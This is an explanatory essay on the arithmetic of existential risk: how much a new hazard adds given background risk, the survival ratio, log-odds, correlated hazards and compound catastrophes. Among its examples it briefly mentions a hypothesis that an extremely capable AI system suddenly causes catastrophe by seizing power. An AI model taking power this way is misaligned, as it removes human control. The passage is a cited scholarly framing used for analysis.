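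AI's contribution is less certain in the 2026 expert panel's answers. If catastrophes caused by AI never overlap with the others, the risk without AI would be 5%, and AI adds 10 points. If they overlap completely, the other dangers alone would produce the whole 15%, and AI adds nothing. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts disagreed about how separate the dangers are. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine, while others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Those shares don't determine how much risk AI adds, because a catastrophe in which AI played a part might have happened without it.

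## Choosing between percentage points, survival ratios, hazard and odds

In the running example, the new hazard adds 5 percentage points to a background risk of 90%. It also halves humanity's chance of survival, from 10% to 5%. Both descriptions are accurate, but the hazard's developers will prefer the first and its opponents the second.

The survival ratio is the chance of survival with the hazard divided by the chance without it, which here is 0.5. Cumulative hazard is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of survival. When survival chances multiply, cumulative hazards add, so the background dangers contribute 2.30 and the new hazard 0.69, for a total of 3.00 after rounding. For small risks, cumulative hazard is almost the same as probability (a 1% risk contributes 0.01005), but cumulative hazard has no upper limit. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance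 of catastrophe, and here they fall from 1:9 to 1:19.

The next table applies all four scales to an independent hazard with a standalone risk of 50%.

| Background risk | Added contribution (points) | Survival ratio | Added cumulative hazard | Odds of survival, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 99:1, 0.98:1 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1:1, 1:3 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1:9, 1:19 |
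| 99% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1:99, 1:199 |

Only the percentage-point change shrinks toward zero as the background risk rises. The survival ratio and the added cumulative hazard stay the same. The extra hazard divides the odds of survival by 101 in the first row but by only slightly more than 2 in the last, where survival is so unlikely that its odds nearly equal its probability.

Anyone who knows the total risk with and without the hazard can calculate all of these figures. The choice of scale matters when people apply a figure from one level of background risk to another, average over several possibilities, or decide what they would give up to avoid the hazard.

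### Sheps's argument for counting the living

Doctors often have to use a trial's side-effect rates to predict the risk for a patient who was already more prone to the problem than the participants were. *Count the living or the dead?*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, includes an example from Martin Modrák in which 1% of trial participants without the drug have a blood clot, compared with 2% of those who take it. A patient whose risk is already 5% would have a 10% risk on the drug if it doubles the risk, 9.6% if it multiplies the odds of a clot by the same factor as in the trial, and 6% if it reduces the chance of avoiding a clot by the same proportion as in the trial.

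In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed measuring harms against the people who would otherwise have been fine, and benefits, such as those of the polio vaccine, against the people who would otherwise have fallen ill. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, explains the argument with Sheps's example of smoking. Smoking can add to the deaths in a given period only by killing people who would otherwise have survived that period. If smoking never saves anyone, the percentage fall in survivors is the share of those people whom it kills. The percentage rise in deaths has no such meaning, because it compares the extra deaths with a group that would have died anyway.

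*Shall we count the living or the dead?*, a lecture by Huitfeldt, gives a simpler example. Suppose 20% of mosquitoes die without an insecticide spray and 60% die with it. The spray's effect can be described as tripling the death rate or halving the survival rate. Now suppose the same spray is used where 40% of mosquitoes would die anyway. Tripling the death rate would mean that 120% die, which is impossible. Halving the survival rate would mean that 70% die. The spray would then add 30 percentage points instead of 40, although it is just as poisonous, because fewer mosquitoes would have survived without it.

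### When the survival ratio stays the same

The survival ratio won't always be the same in both tests. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, set out conditions under which it would be. In their main example, some people carry a "switch", such as a gene, that makes penicillin trigger a severe allergic reaction. The survival ratio (here, the ratio of the chances of avoiding a reaction) will be equal in two groups of patients if:

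- penicillin never prevents a reaction in someone who would otherwise have had one;
- carriers of the switch are no more or less likely than others to have a reaction from another cause;
- the switch is equally common in both groups.

The survival ratio is then the share of people without the switch. For existential risk, the "people" are possible futures, and the switch is whatever would make the new hazard fatal. The share of futures with the switch is the standalone risk, r, so the survival ratio is 1 − r.

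These assumptions are equivalent to the product rule's, so the survival ratio doesn't help someone who doubts that the hazards are independent. If we don't know how the hazards are related, the one in the running example could add anywhere from 0 to 10 points, so the survival ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 0.

In the penicillin example, a hazard that multiplied total risk by the same factor everywhere would require a gene that protects its carriers from every allergic reaction as long as they avoid penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this biologically unrealistic. For humanity, it would require that no other danger could be fatal unless the new technology existed. They also prove that no kind of switch supports a stable odds ratio. A list of the factors that determine who responds to a drug can guarantee the same odds ratio in two groups only if it guarantees that every other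 measure is the same too.

Sheps's rule for benefits doesn't carry over to existential risk as easily. It works for a vaccine against one disease, but Huitfeldt and colleagues exclude deaths from all causes from the rule, because no treatment could guarantee survival whatever else happened. Total existential risk also combines all causes. Removing the hazard in the running example doubles the chance of survival, whether from 5% to 10% or from 49.5% to 99%, but it reduces total risk by about 5% in the first case and 98% in the second. The survival ratio is therefore the more stable measure for removing a hazard as well as for adding one.

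Risk factors need a different measure. Suppose war between great powers kills nobody's future directly but raises the cumulative hazard from every other danger by a tenth. It would then add 0.1 percentage points if the chance of survival were otherwise 99%, 3.3 points if it were 50%, and 2.1 points if it were 10%. The survival ratio would fall from 0.999 to 0.93 and then to 0.79. What stays constant is the ratio of the two cumulative hazards,

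log(1 − P) / log(1 − B)

where P is the total risk with the war and B is the risk without it. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, call this the cumulative hazard ratio. A risk factor of this kind matters little in a safe world and adds most when the background risk is around 60%, so a low background risk does not make it more important, as it would for an independent hazard.

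### Objections to the survival ratio

Shannin and Brumback object to using Sheps's rule alone. In their example, an exposure raises men's risk of a bad outcome from 70% to 90% and women's from 20% to 30%. Women's risk rises by half and men's by less than a third, so women seem worse affected. But men's chance of avoiding the outcome falls by two thirds and women's by an eighth, so men seem worse affected. If all four risks are random numbers between 0% and 100%, the two comparisons disagree one time in six. Shannin and Brumback advise researchers to make both comparisons and discuss any disagreement.

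Sheps's rule requires researchers to know whether a treatment raises or lowers the risk, and Gelman points out that they may not know this in advance. This is a serious problem for technologies that could remove other dangers. Suppose a technology would be fatal in half of all futures but would eliminate every other danger in the rest. The chance of survival with the technology is then 50%, whatever the background risk. But the survival ratio is 0.51 if the background risk is 1% and 5 if the background risk is 90%, so the ratio depends on the background risk as well as the technology.

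The switch can be independent of the other causes at any level of background risk, because the same person can have both the switch and another sufficient cause. In the running example, 45 of the 100 futures have both. Modrák defends the survival ratio but suspects that this independence is possible only when the outcome is rare. If many people are going to have a blood clot anyway, Modrák reasons, fewer can be left for the drug to affect, because the total can't exceed 100%. This would be true if nobody could have both the switch and another sufficient cause.

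Several readers of Gelman's post objected that patients want to know their actual risk with and without a treatment, not the ratio between their chances of avoiding harm. A defender of the ratio agreed, and said it is meant for predicting those risks for patients unlike the ones in the trial. The predicted risk can depend heavily on which ratio is used. An Israeli study found that the Pfizer Covid vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high risk of 1%, multiplying by 3.2 gives a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while the survival ratio from the same study, 0.999973, gives 1.0027%.

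The readers' complaint applies to existential risk too, because anyone deciding whether to accept a hazard that halves the chance of survival needs to know what that chance would be without it.

### Recovering the standalone risk

Forecasters sometimes give the total risk with and without a hazard, but not the hazard's standalone risk. Rearranging the product rule gives

r = (P − B) / (1 − B)

which is one minus the survival ratio. In the running example, r is 5% divided by 10%, or 50%. Toxicologists know this as Abbott's formula. According to Huitfeldt, W. S. Abbott, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, proposed it in 1925 to measure how well insect sprays work, and entomologists still use it. For the mosquitoes, it gives (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 50%. Simply subtracting the two death rates gives 40%, because a fifth of the mosquitoes that the spray could kill would have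 died without it.

If the hazards are not independent, the formula gives the chance that the new hazard would be fatal in the futures that the other dangers spare. The totals don't show how often it would be fatal in the remaining futures, which end in catastrophe either way. If the new hazard raises total risk from 90% to 95%, its standalone risk could be anything from 5% to 95%. If it raises total risk from 1% to 50.5%, its standalone risk must be between 49.5% and 50.5%.

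Even if the hazards are independent, a high background risk turns small errors in the total into large errors in the standalone risk. With a background risk of 90%, lowering the total from 95% to 94% cuts the standalone risk from 50% to 40%. With a background risk of 99%, a total of 99.1% implies a standalone risk of 10% and a total of 99.9% implies 90%, but no forecaster can tell those totals apart. If the background risk is 100%, the formula divides zero by zero, so any standalone risk fits.

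Psychologists use the same formula to describe how people learn about causes. In *From Covariation to Causation*, Cheng (1997) argued that people infer an unobservable "causal power" from the patterns they observe. When a cause produces an effect, its power is the chance that it would produce that effect if no other cause were present. Like Abbott's formula, the calculation assumes that the cause is independent of the others. It also assumes that nothing prevents the cause from working.

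If everyone in a trial already has a headache, the trial can't show whether a drug causes headaches. Experimenters call this a ceiling effect. *Why Causation Need not Follow From Statistical Association* reports an experiment in which people with no special training also took account of it. They also recognized that you can test whether something prevents an effect only if the effect sometimes occurs without it.

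Likewise, a new weapon would add nothing to total risk in a world already certain to end in catastrophe, but that is no evidence that the weapon is safe. Someone who expects catastrophe anyway can't use the lack of added risk to reassure people who think catastrophe is less likely.

Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) describe two studies in which a medicine has the same causal power but raises the risk of a headache by 25 percentage points in one and by 75 in the other. This would happen if the medicine caused headaches in 75% of people who would not otherwise have had one, and if two thirds of the people in the first study, but none in the second, would have had headaches anyway. Huitfeldt cites this work as evidence that people use causal power, not the percentage-point difference, to generalize from one situation to another.

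Cheng and Novick (2005), in *Constraints and Nonconstraints in Causal Learning*, say that the goal of learning about causes is an understanding that can guide decisions. A hazard's standalone risk can help guide decisions even when people disagree about the background risk, because each person can combine it with their own estimate. But they still have to multiply the standalone risk by the chance of surviving the background risk before they know how much a decision would change the overall chance of survival.

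### A model in which each threat halves survival

The difference between the scales is easy to see in *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013), which models civilizations that each face N independent threats. The paper assumes that the share of civilizations surviving a given threat is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average share is one half, so the expected chance of surviving all N threats is 1/2ᴺ.

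| Number of threats | Expected survival | Points added by the last threat | Odds of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 1:1 |
| 2 | 25% | 25 | 1:3 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5 | 1:7 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1 | 1:31 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1:1,023 |

The tenth threat is as deadly as the first, but it adds about a five-hundredth as many percentage points to the total risk because the other nine leave so little chance of survival for it to reduce.

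The model suits someone who knows how many threats there are but nothing else about them. They would give asteroids a 50% chance of ending civilization, whereas Ord gives them one in a million. Counting natural and engineered pandemics as two threats instead of one would halve the expected chance of survival, even though the actual dangers would be the same.

Gerig and colleagues also let the number of threats vary. In one version, half of all civilizations survive each threat, and the number of threats averages three but may be zero or many. Their formula then gives an expected chance of survival of 40% (the paper prints 80%, an arithmetic error). With exactly three threats, it would be 12.5%. The expected chance is higher when the number is uncertain because there might be only one threat, or none.

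The paper then lowers its estimates with a version of the doomsday argument, in which humanity's early place in its own history is evidence that few civilizations last long. That inference is controversial, but the halving does not depend on it.

Averaging on a logarithmic scale can also be misleading. In the model with five threats, the average cumulative hazard is 5, which corresponds to a 0.7% chance of survival. But averaging the survival probabilities gives 3.1%, which is the right figure for anyone who wants to know how likely they are to survive. The average hazard is so high because it gives great weight to the possibility that some of the threats are almost impossible to survive.

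### Counting progress in log-odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2022 that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe should measure their progress in log-odds of survival. He believed that humanity's chances were close to zero. Even work that doubled them would leave them close to zero, which made it hard to stay motivated. On a log-odds scale, doubling the odds always adds one bit, however low they were to start with. In the running example, the new hazard lowers the log-odds of survival by 1.08 bits.

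One advantage of this scale is that people who disagree about the total risk may still agree about the value of a piece of work. Suppose a research result doubles the odds of survival. An optimist might raise the chance from 80% to 89%, and a pessimist from 1% to 2%. The gain is 9 percentage points for the optimist and 1 for the pessimist, but one bit for both.

Log-odds are also the right measure of effort in one simple model. Suppose that humanity survives if the quality of its safety research exceeds some unknown threshold, and that beliefs about the threshold follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve. Each unit of quality then adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival. An independent hazard, however, multiplies the chance of survival by a fixed factor, not the odds, so the hazard in the first table lowers the log-odds of survival by 6.7 bits at a background risk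 of 1% but by only one bit at 99%.

Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage a common response to bad odds, which is to assume that some fatal problem doesn't exist because otherwise all is lost anyway. People who do this once tend to do it again. After three such assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real.

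### Testing the scales against expected value

If survival is worth V and catastrophe is worth nothing, raising the chance of survival by some amount is worth V times that amount. Expected value therefore follows percentage points. The value of one bit depends on where it starts:

| Chance of survival before | After gaining one bit | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
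| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Gaining one bit, which means doubling the odds of survival, adds about 16.7 percentage points when the chance of survival is 50% but only about 0.1 points when it is 0.1%. The first gain is therefore worth about 167 times as much, and someone willing to make the same sacrifice for either would be giving up far too much for the smaller gain or far too little for the larger one.

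In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2020) says that equal steps on an ideal scale would deserve equal spending. Howes found no good argument that log-odds have this property, and noted that statisticians use them mostly for mathematical convenience. Percentage points have it only if survival is always worth the same. Halving a one-off extinction risk of 50% lowers it by 25 percentage points, while halving a risk of 1% lowers it by half a point. But Howes calculates that if these are annual risks, permanently halving the 50% risk adds two years to humanity's expected future, while permanently halving the 1% risk adds 100 years.

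Maximizing average log-odds can also lead to bad decisions under uncertainty. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival, and a study could reveal whether the true figure is 2% or 18%, with each equally likely. The study does no harm and its results might help, but the average log-odds after it would equal the log-odds of a 6.3% chance of survival. Someone maximizing average log-odds would therefore think the study had made things worse. They would also prefer a guaranteed 8% chance of survival to an even gamble between 2% and 18%.

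A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can reply that log-odds are only a guide to everyday work, and that the ultimate aim is still to maximize the probability of survival. When that probability is very low, small improvements that build on one another may be the only way to achieve a large one. Used this way, log-odds rarely conflict with percentage points. If two projects start from the same chance of survival and their effects are certain, every scale ranks them in the same order, because each scale either always rises or always falls as that chance increases.

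The scales answer different questions:

| Question | Scale | Answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the hazard change the chance of catastrophe? | Percentage points | 5 points |
| How much of the remaining chance of survival does it destroy? | Survival ratio | Half |
| How much would it contribute alongside any other independent dangers? | Cumulative hazard | 0.69 |
| How far does it move the odds, for people comparing progress from different starting points? | Log-odds of survival | 1.08 bits |

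Someone who is unsure of the background risk should average the percentage points a hazard adds across the possible background risks, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the background risk is 90% and a 10% chance that it is only 1%. An independent hazard with a standalone risk of 50% adds 5 points in the first case and 49.5 in the second, for an average of about 9.5. More than half of this expected added risk comes from the unlikely second case, and considering only the first would underestimate the total by almost half.

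## Checking whether the hazards are linked

That average of 9.5 points assumes the hazard would be equally deadly whichever figure for the background risk is right. But the reasons people are unsure about the background risk often make them unsure about a new hazard too. For example, someone who doubts that governments could contain a pandemic may also doubt that they could control a new weapon.

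Hazards can be linked in two ways. A shared cause, or a shared unknown, can make several hazards fatal in the same futures. One hazard can also change how dangerous the others are. Either kind of link can make the product rule badly wrong, but the ceiling still holds.

### One unknown behind several risks

Suppose you find two views of the coming century equally likely. The background risk is 99% on the pessimistic view and 5% on the optimistic one. Your overall background risk is then 52%, so a new hazard can add at most 48 points. If the hazard's standalone risk averages 20% across the two views, the product rule gives an added risk of 20% of 48, or 9.6 points. The true figure depends on the hazard's standalone risk under each view.

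| Standalone risk on the pessimistic view | Standalone risk on the optimistic view | Added contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 9.6 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0% | 40% | 19 |

In the second row, the hazard is dangerous only if the other dangers would almost certainly ruin the future anyway, while in the third it is dangerous only if humanity would otherwise be fairly safe. The averages are the same in every row, so a reader cannot tell from them alone which case applies. The Fréchet bounds for these averages are 0 and 20 points. The second row is close to the lower bound and the third is close to the upper.

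The first row shows that uncertainty about the background risk does no harm by itself. The product rule fails only when the estimate for the hazard changes along with it. If the hazards are independent within each view, then

added contribution = r × (1 − B) − cov(r, B)

where r and B are the averages across the views. The last term is the covariance, which measures how far the two risks rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. In the second row, that is 19.8% minus 10.4%, or 9.4 points, which reduces the product rule's 9.6 to 0.2. In the third row the covariance is −9.4 points, which raises the answer to 19.

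The covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how far each risk typically lies from its average. If that product is small enough, the covariance can be ignored. In Ord's table, AI adds 9.1 percentage points by the product rule. Suppose the estimate for AI is typically off by 10 points and the estimate for everything else by 9, so each error is about as large as the estimate itself. Shared uncertainty could then change AI's contribution by at most 0.9 points in either direction.

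Links between hazards have a larger effect when many hazards depend on the same unknown. Ten independent dangers of 10% each produce a background risk of 65%, and an eleventh adds 3.5 points. Suppose instead that either all eleven are independent 20% risks or all eleven are harmless, with equal probability. Each still averages 10%, but the background risk from the first ten falls to 45%. The most that another danger could add rises from 35 points to 55, but the eleventh adds only 1.1 points, compared with the 5.5 that the product rule would give.

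A forecaster can avoid the covariance by asking a different question. If the new hazard leaves the others unchanged, its added contribution is always

r × (the chance that the other dangers would spare humanity, given that this hazard would be fatal)

In the second row of the table, if you learned that the hazard would be fatal, you would know that the pessimistic view is correct. The chance of surviving the other dangers would then be 1%, so the hazard adds 20% of 1%, or 0.2 percentage points. In the third row, you would know that the optimistic view is correct, so the hazard adds 20% of 95%, or 19 points. The product rule holds only when learning that the hazard would be fatal wouldn't change the chance you assign to surviving the other dangers.

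The arithmetic is the same if we replace the two views with two kinds of future, such as one with competent governments and one without. But people's options differ, because research might reveal which view is correct but can't make the better one true, whereas a government might be able to change a common cause of the hazards.

### Why hazards might be fatal in the same futures

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a danger has to get through. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability that a danger causes extinction is

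p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. The second and third figures are conditional on the earlier layers having failed. This is easy to overlook, because whatever defeated the first layer may have weakened the next.

Suppose that half of all futures have competent governments. In those futures, a danger gets through each of the three layers 10% of the time, so it causes extinction 0.1% of the time. In the other half, it gets through each layer 50% of the time and causes extinction 12.5% of the time. The average risk of extinction is 6.3%. An analyst who averaged each layer separately would put every layer's failure rate at 30% and the risk of extinction at only 2.7%.

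A second, identical danger would add 5.5 points, close to the product rule's 5.9. So in a fairly safe world, bad government matters mainly because it makes each danger worse, and the overlap between the dangers is a minor correction.

Two dangers may also depend on the same layer for a physical reason. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a large asteroid strike and a nuclear war started by a false alarm very differently at the first two layers, but at the third, both could kill the survivors by darkening the sky and ruining harvests for years. Suppose there is an even chance that people could feed themselves through such a period, and that they could do so after either event or after neither. If the two events are each 10% likely and occur independently, the second adds 4.5 percentage points of extinction risk, compared with 4.75 under the product rule. If each is 80% likely, the second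 adds 8 points, compared with 24 under the product rule.

There is some evidence that the same qualities protect people from many dangers. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 study of which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, covers seven threats, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics. The qualities that help most often are geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralization. ÓhÉigeartaigh makes a related argument that a civilization that avoids or copes well with lesser catastrophes will be far better placed to meet a threat of extinction. If so, in futures where humanity handles one danger badly, it is likely to handle the next one badly too.

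### Why hazards might exclude each other

Some dangers need opposite conditions. A war between great powers requires rivals, while a permanent worldwide tyranny requires a single government that nobody can challenge. Futures prone to one should therefore be less prone to the other, which brings their combined risk closer to the sum of the two separate risks.

*No Place to Hide?* finds that many of the protective qualities it identifies also conflict with one another, and that no place is resilient against every threat. Australia does well against the widest range of them, but even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. A country that cut itself off could keep out a pandemic and then run short of fuel or medicine after some other disaster. If countries are isolated in half of all futures and closely connected in the rest, shortages may do most of their damage in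 the isolated futures and pandemics in the connected ones.

Bad government and international rivalry can have opposite effects on how much one more hazard adds to existential risk. Finding one plausible link is no reason to stop looking, since another might cancel its effect.

### When one hazard changes the others

In all these cases, the new hazard doesn't change the other dangers. Suppose instead that the background risk is 40% and a new weapon has a standalone risk of 1%, but the weapon also makes governments so suspicious of one another that the risk from everything else rises to 55%. The chance of survival falls from 60% to 99% of 45%, or about 44.5%. The weapon therefore adds about 15.5 points of risk, compared with the 0.6 points given by the product rule.

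If B′ is the risk from the other dangers once the new hazard exists, the correct formula is

added contribution = (B′ − B) + r × (1 − B′)

Here the first term is 15 points and the second is 0.45 points. If the weapon instead frightened governments into cooperating, lowering the risk from everything else to 25%, the first term would be −15 points and the second 0.75, so total risk would fall by about 14 points. The ceiling is 60 points in both cases.

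When a hazard already exists, the background risk in the formula is the risk that would remain without it. The other dangers amount to 55% today, with the weapon in the world, but would amount to 40% without it, so the weapon can add at most 60 points. An analyst who uses 55% as the background risk will wrongly put the maximum at 45 points, because the weapon causes some of that 55%.

Risk factors, such as war between great powers, act mainly through the first part of the formula, as do their opposites, which the EA Forum's entry *Existential risk factor* calls security factors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count regional wars as risk factors. Even a war that never spreads can damage the international cooperation that many defences depend on.

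It isn't always clear whether a factor makes B′ higher or lower than B. Tension between powerful countries, for example, could do either. It makes it harder for them to agree on safety rules and encourages them to build new weapons, but it also gives them a reason to invest in defences and may lead them to adopt different policies, so that one bad idea is less likely to ruin all of them.

A risk factor can also make several layers more likely to fail. If a war made each of the three layers 20% more likely to fail, the probability of extinction from any hazard that has to pass all three would rise by about 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73.

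### Catastrophes that need two events

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, to explain how disasters combine. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted many flights to the airport where the planes collided, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Neither the attack nor the ordinary hazards of a busy airport would have caused the collision alone.

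*Compound existential risk*, another EA Forum entry, applies the idea to humanity's future. A compound existential risk arises from two or more distinct events, none of which has to be an existential risk by itself. The entry's example is climate change, which might increase international tension and so start a race to build AI.

In 2013 Seth Baum and two colleagues described a particularly clear case of linked hazards, which they called a "double catastrophe." Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a few years, so the spraying has to continue. If a war or pandemic stopped it, the warming it had held back would return quickly, and the survivors of the first disaster would face a second.

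Suppose civilization has a 10% chance of collapsing this century and, if it collapses, a 5% chance of failing to recover. The existential risk from collapse is then 0.5%. If spraying raised the chance of failing to recover to 30%, the risk would be 3%. Spraying would therefore add 2.5 percentage points, even though it harms nobody while civilization is intact. But if spraying also reduced the probability of collapse from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.3%. The same technology can be both a risk factor and a security factor, and its contribution to existential risk depends on both effects.

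Researchers who study systemic risk call a danger like the return of the warming latent, because present actions create it but it becomes active only in certain futures. Their recent work on global catastrophes considers how vulnerable the world is and how damage spreads, as well as the event that strikes. For example, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 did little direct damage but caused billions of dollars in trade losses.

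Growing connections between countries can make local disasters rarer and global ones more likely. If ten regions each have a 10% chance of losing their food supply, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. Trade might reduce each region's chance of failure to 1% by letting the regions cover one another's shortages. But if trade also makes them so dependent on one another that they all fail together, the chance of a worldwide failure is also 1%, which is 100 million times higher than before.

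Real regions would fall between these extremes. A good record with small shocks is weak evidence about large ones, because the connections helped to absorb the small shocks.

### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI by contrasting two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable system causes a sudden catastrophe, for example by seizing power. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

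Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, people who don't trust official information are less likely to cooperate in an emergency.

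On this hypothesis, an analyst can easily attribute the catastrophe to the wrong hazard. Suppose a severe drought, unrelated to AI, is certain to occur this century, and civilization would normally have a 99% chance of recovering from it. If AI weakens institutions enough to cut that chance to 90%, AI adds 9 percentage points to existential risk. An analyst who classified catastrophes by their final trigger would put the risk from drought at 10% and the risk from AI at zero. The analyst might then count the full 10% as background risk when estimating what AI adds, although only 1% would remain without AI.

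Standalone risks are equally unhelpful when damage causes collapse only past a threshold. If a society can withstand any three of four disruptions but not all four, and each has an independent 50% chance of occurring, the probability of collapse is 6.25%. Preventing any one disruption would remove that entire risk, but the product rule implies that none of them matters, because each has a standalone risk of zero.

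The accumulative hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe, but Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability or specify where the critical thresholds lie. The hypothesis also requires damage to build up faster than societies repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is downward. Someone who thinks that people usually adapt to new technologies will expect most such sequences to stop well short of collapse. The collapse also has to be permanent, which is a demanding condition.

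Kasirzadeh notes that Ord's book describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. The ceiling applies equally to a slow decline, provided forecasters can say what would count as permanent failure and by what date.

### Evidence on the size of the links

The joint effect of two hazards may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Epidemiologists can sometimes find out which by comparing people exposed to one hazard, the other, both or neither. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) mentions people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, and the possibility that air pollution makes Covid-19 worse. Nobody can make this comparison for existential hazards, and Wiener adds that such catastrophes would be too rare and too devastating for societies to learn from experience.

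The best-known estimate of a link between hazards is Ord's personal judgement, given in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, that great-power war accounts for a tenth of total risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. He puts the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%. If nuclear weapons are the main way such a war could directly destroy humanity's future, more than nine tenths of the war's contribution comes through other dangers.

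*Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a great-power war in roughly the next 30 years at about one in three. At a constant rate, that is about 74% over a century. By a rough calculation, a war would then have to raise existential risk by about 2.3 points on average to contribute Ord's 1.7 points. But 80,000 Hours also thinks the next such war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties. If nine wars in ten made no difference to existential risk, the tenth would have to raise it by more than 20 points.

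That effect is large but not absurd for a war that wrecked most of the world's governments. The required effect would be smaller if the fear of war does much of the harm. Countries that expect a war may build dangerous weapons even if they never fight, and removing the prospect of war would remove that danger too.

War could be a serious risk factor even if the chance of a war that kills everyone is tiny. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the EA Forum, disputes earlier estimates of that chance. A researcher who had made such estimates replied that they were probably too high, but thought the post's own figure was so small that something must have gone wrong.

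News about a risk factor should change the estimates for many hazards at once. In *The Precipice*, Ord called it "almost unthinkable" that great powers would go to war with each other that decade. He later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had considerably increased the danger. Someone who accepts his view that such a war is a risk factor should also raise their estimates for engineered pandemics and AI, even if they have learned nothing new about either technology.

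Research on combined catastrophes mostly shows what could happen and gives little indication of how likely it is. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites two exercises from 2009 in which researchers wrote scenarios that combined natural disasters with man-made ones. In one exercise, each of three combinations was enough to eliminate humanity, though no single event in it would have been. Writers of such scenarios choose events that lead to extinction, so the results don't show how often real disasters would combine in that way.

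The same paper treats extinction from a single cause and extinction from several causes as separate categories. To prevent double counting, an asteroid that kills everyone is a different entry from an asteroid that kills the survivors of a war. But anyone calculating how much asteroids add to the total has to remove both, because neither catastrophe could happen without an asteroid.

### Signs that someone has assumed independence without a reason

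*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* reports that most economic models still treat hazards as independent. Wiener suggests some reasons why institutions consider one risk at a time. Agencies have narrow missions and limited legal powers, and thinking about everything at once is costly. These are understandable reasons for dividing up the work, but they are no evidence that the hazards are unrelated. Several features of an estimate suggest that its author has not considered the question:

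- The author multiplies chances of survival together without explaining why that is legitimate. The case for independence is fairly convincing for an asteroid and a computer virus, at least as regards what sets them off, and much less so for two weapons that the same governments control.

- The same condition appears in the explanation of several risks. If an author writes that a pandemic would be fatal "if countries fail to cooperate", and later writes the same about AI, the two estimates share a cause.

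- Each estimate comes from a different specialist. An expert on pandemics may assume that hospitals and governments are working normally, and an expert on nuclear war may assume that there is no pandemic. Combining their figures leaves out every future in which one disaster makes the other worse.

- The list gives almost no weight to anything that couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself. War and climate change will then look unimportant even if they make every other entry more dangerous.

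- Removing a hazard from the calculation leaves every other figure exactly as it was. This may be right for exploding stars. It is unlikely to be right for AI or great-power war, either of which could change how governments deal with everything else.

- The stated range for the total doesn't fit the ranges for its parts. Suppose that ten dangers are each put at 2%, give or take 2 points. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is about 18%, give or take 5 points. If every estimate is wrong in the same direction, the total could be anything from 0 to 34%. An author who gives the wider range for the total believes that the errors have a common source, and can't consistently use the product rule with the averages.

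## Placing the hazards in time

The calculations so far cover a fixed period, usually a century, and count a catastrophe in the first year the same as one in the last. The choice of period can change the answer enormously. A hazard that is equally deadly throughout can look serious over a few decades but harmless over a thousand years.

Suppose existing dangers have a constant hazard rate b, and a new, independent hazard has a constant hazard rate a. Each short stretch of time multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor, so the chance of surviving both for a time T is exp(−(a + b)T). This gives

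total risk = 1 − exp(−(a + b)T)

added contribution = exp(−bT) − exp(−(a + b)T)

The added contribution still follows the product rule. As the period gets longer, the new hazard's standalone risk, 1 − exp(−aT), rises toward 100%, while the ceiling, exp(−bT), falls toward zero. Their product therefore rises at first and then shrinks. With b at 2% a year and a at 1% a year, the figures are:

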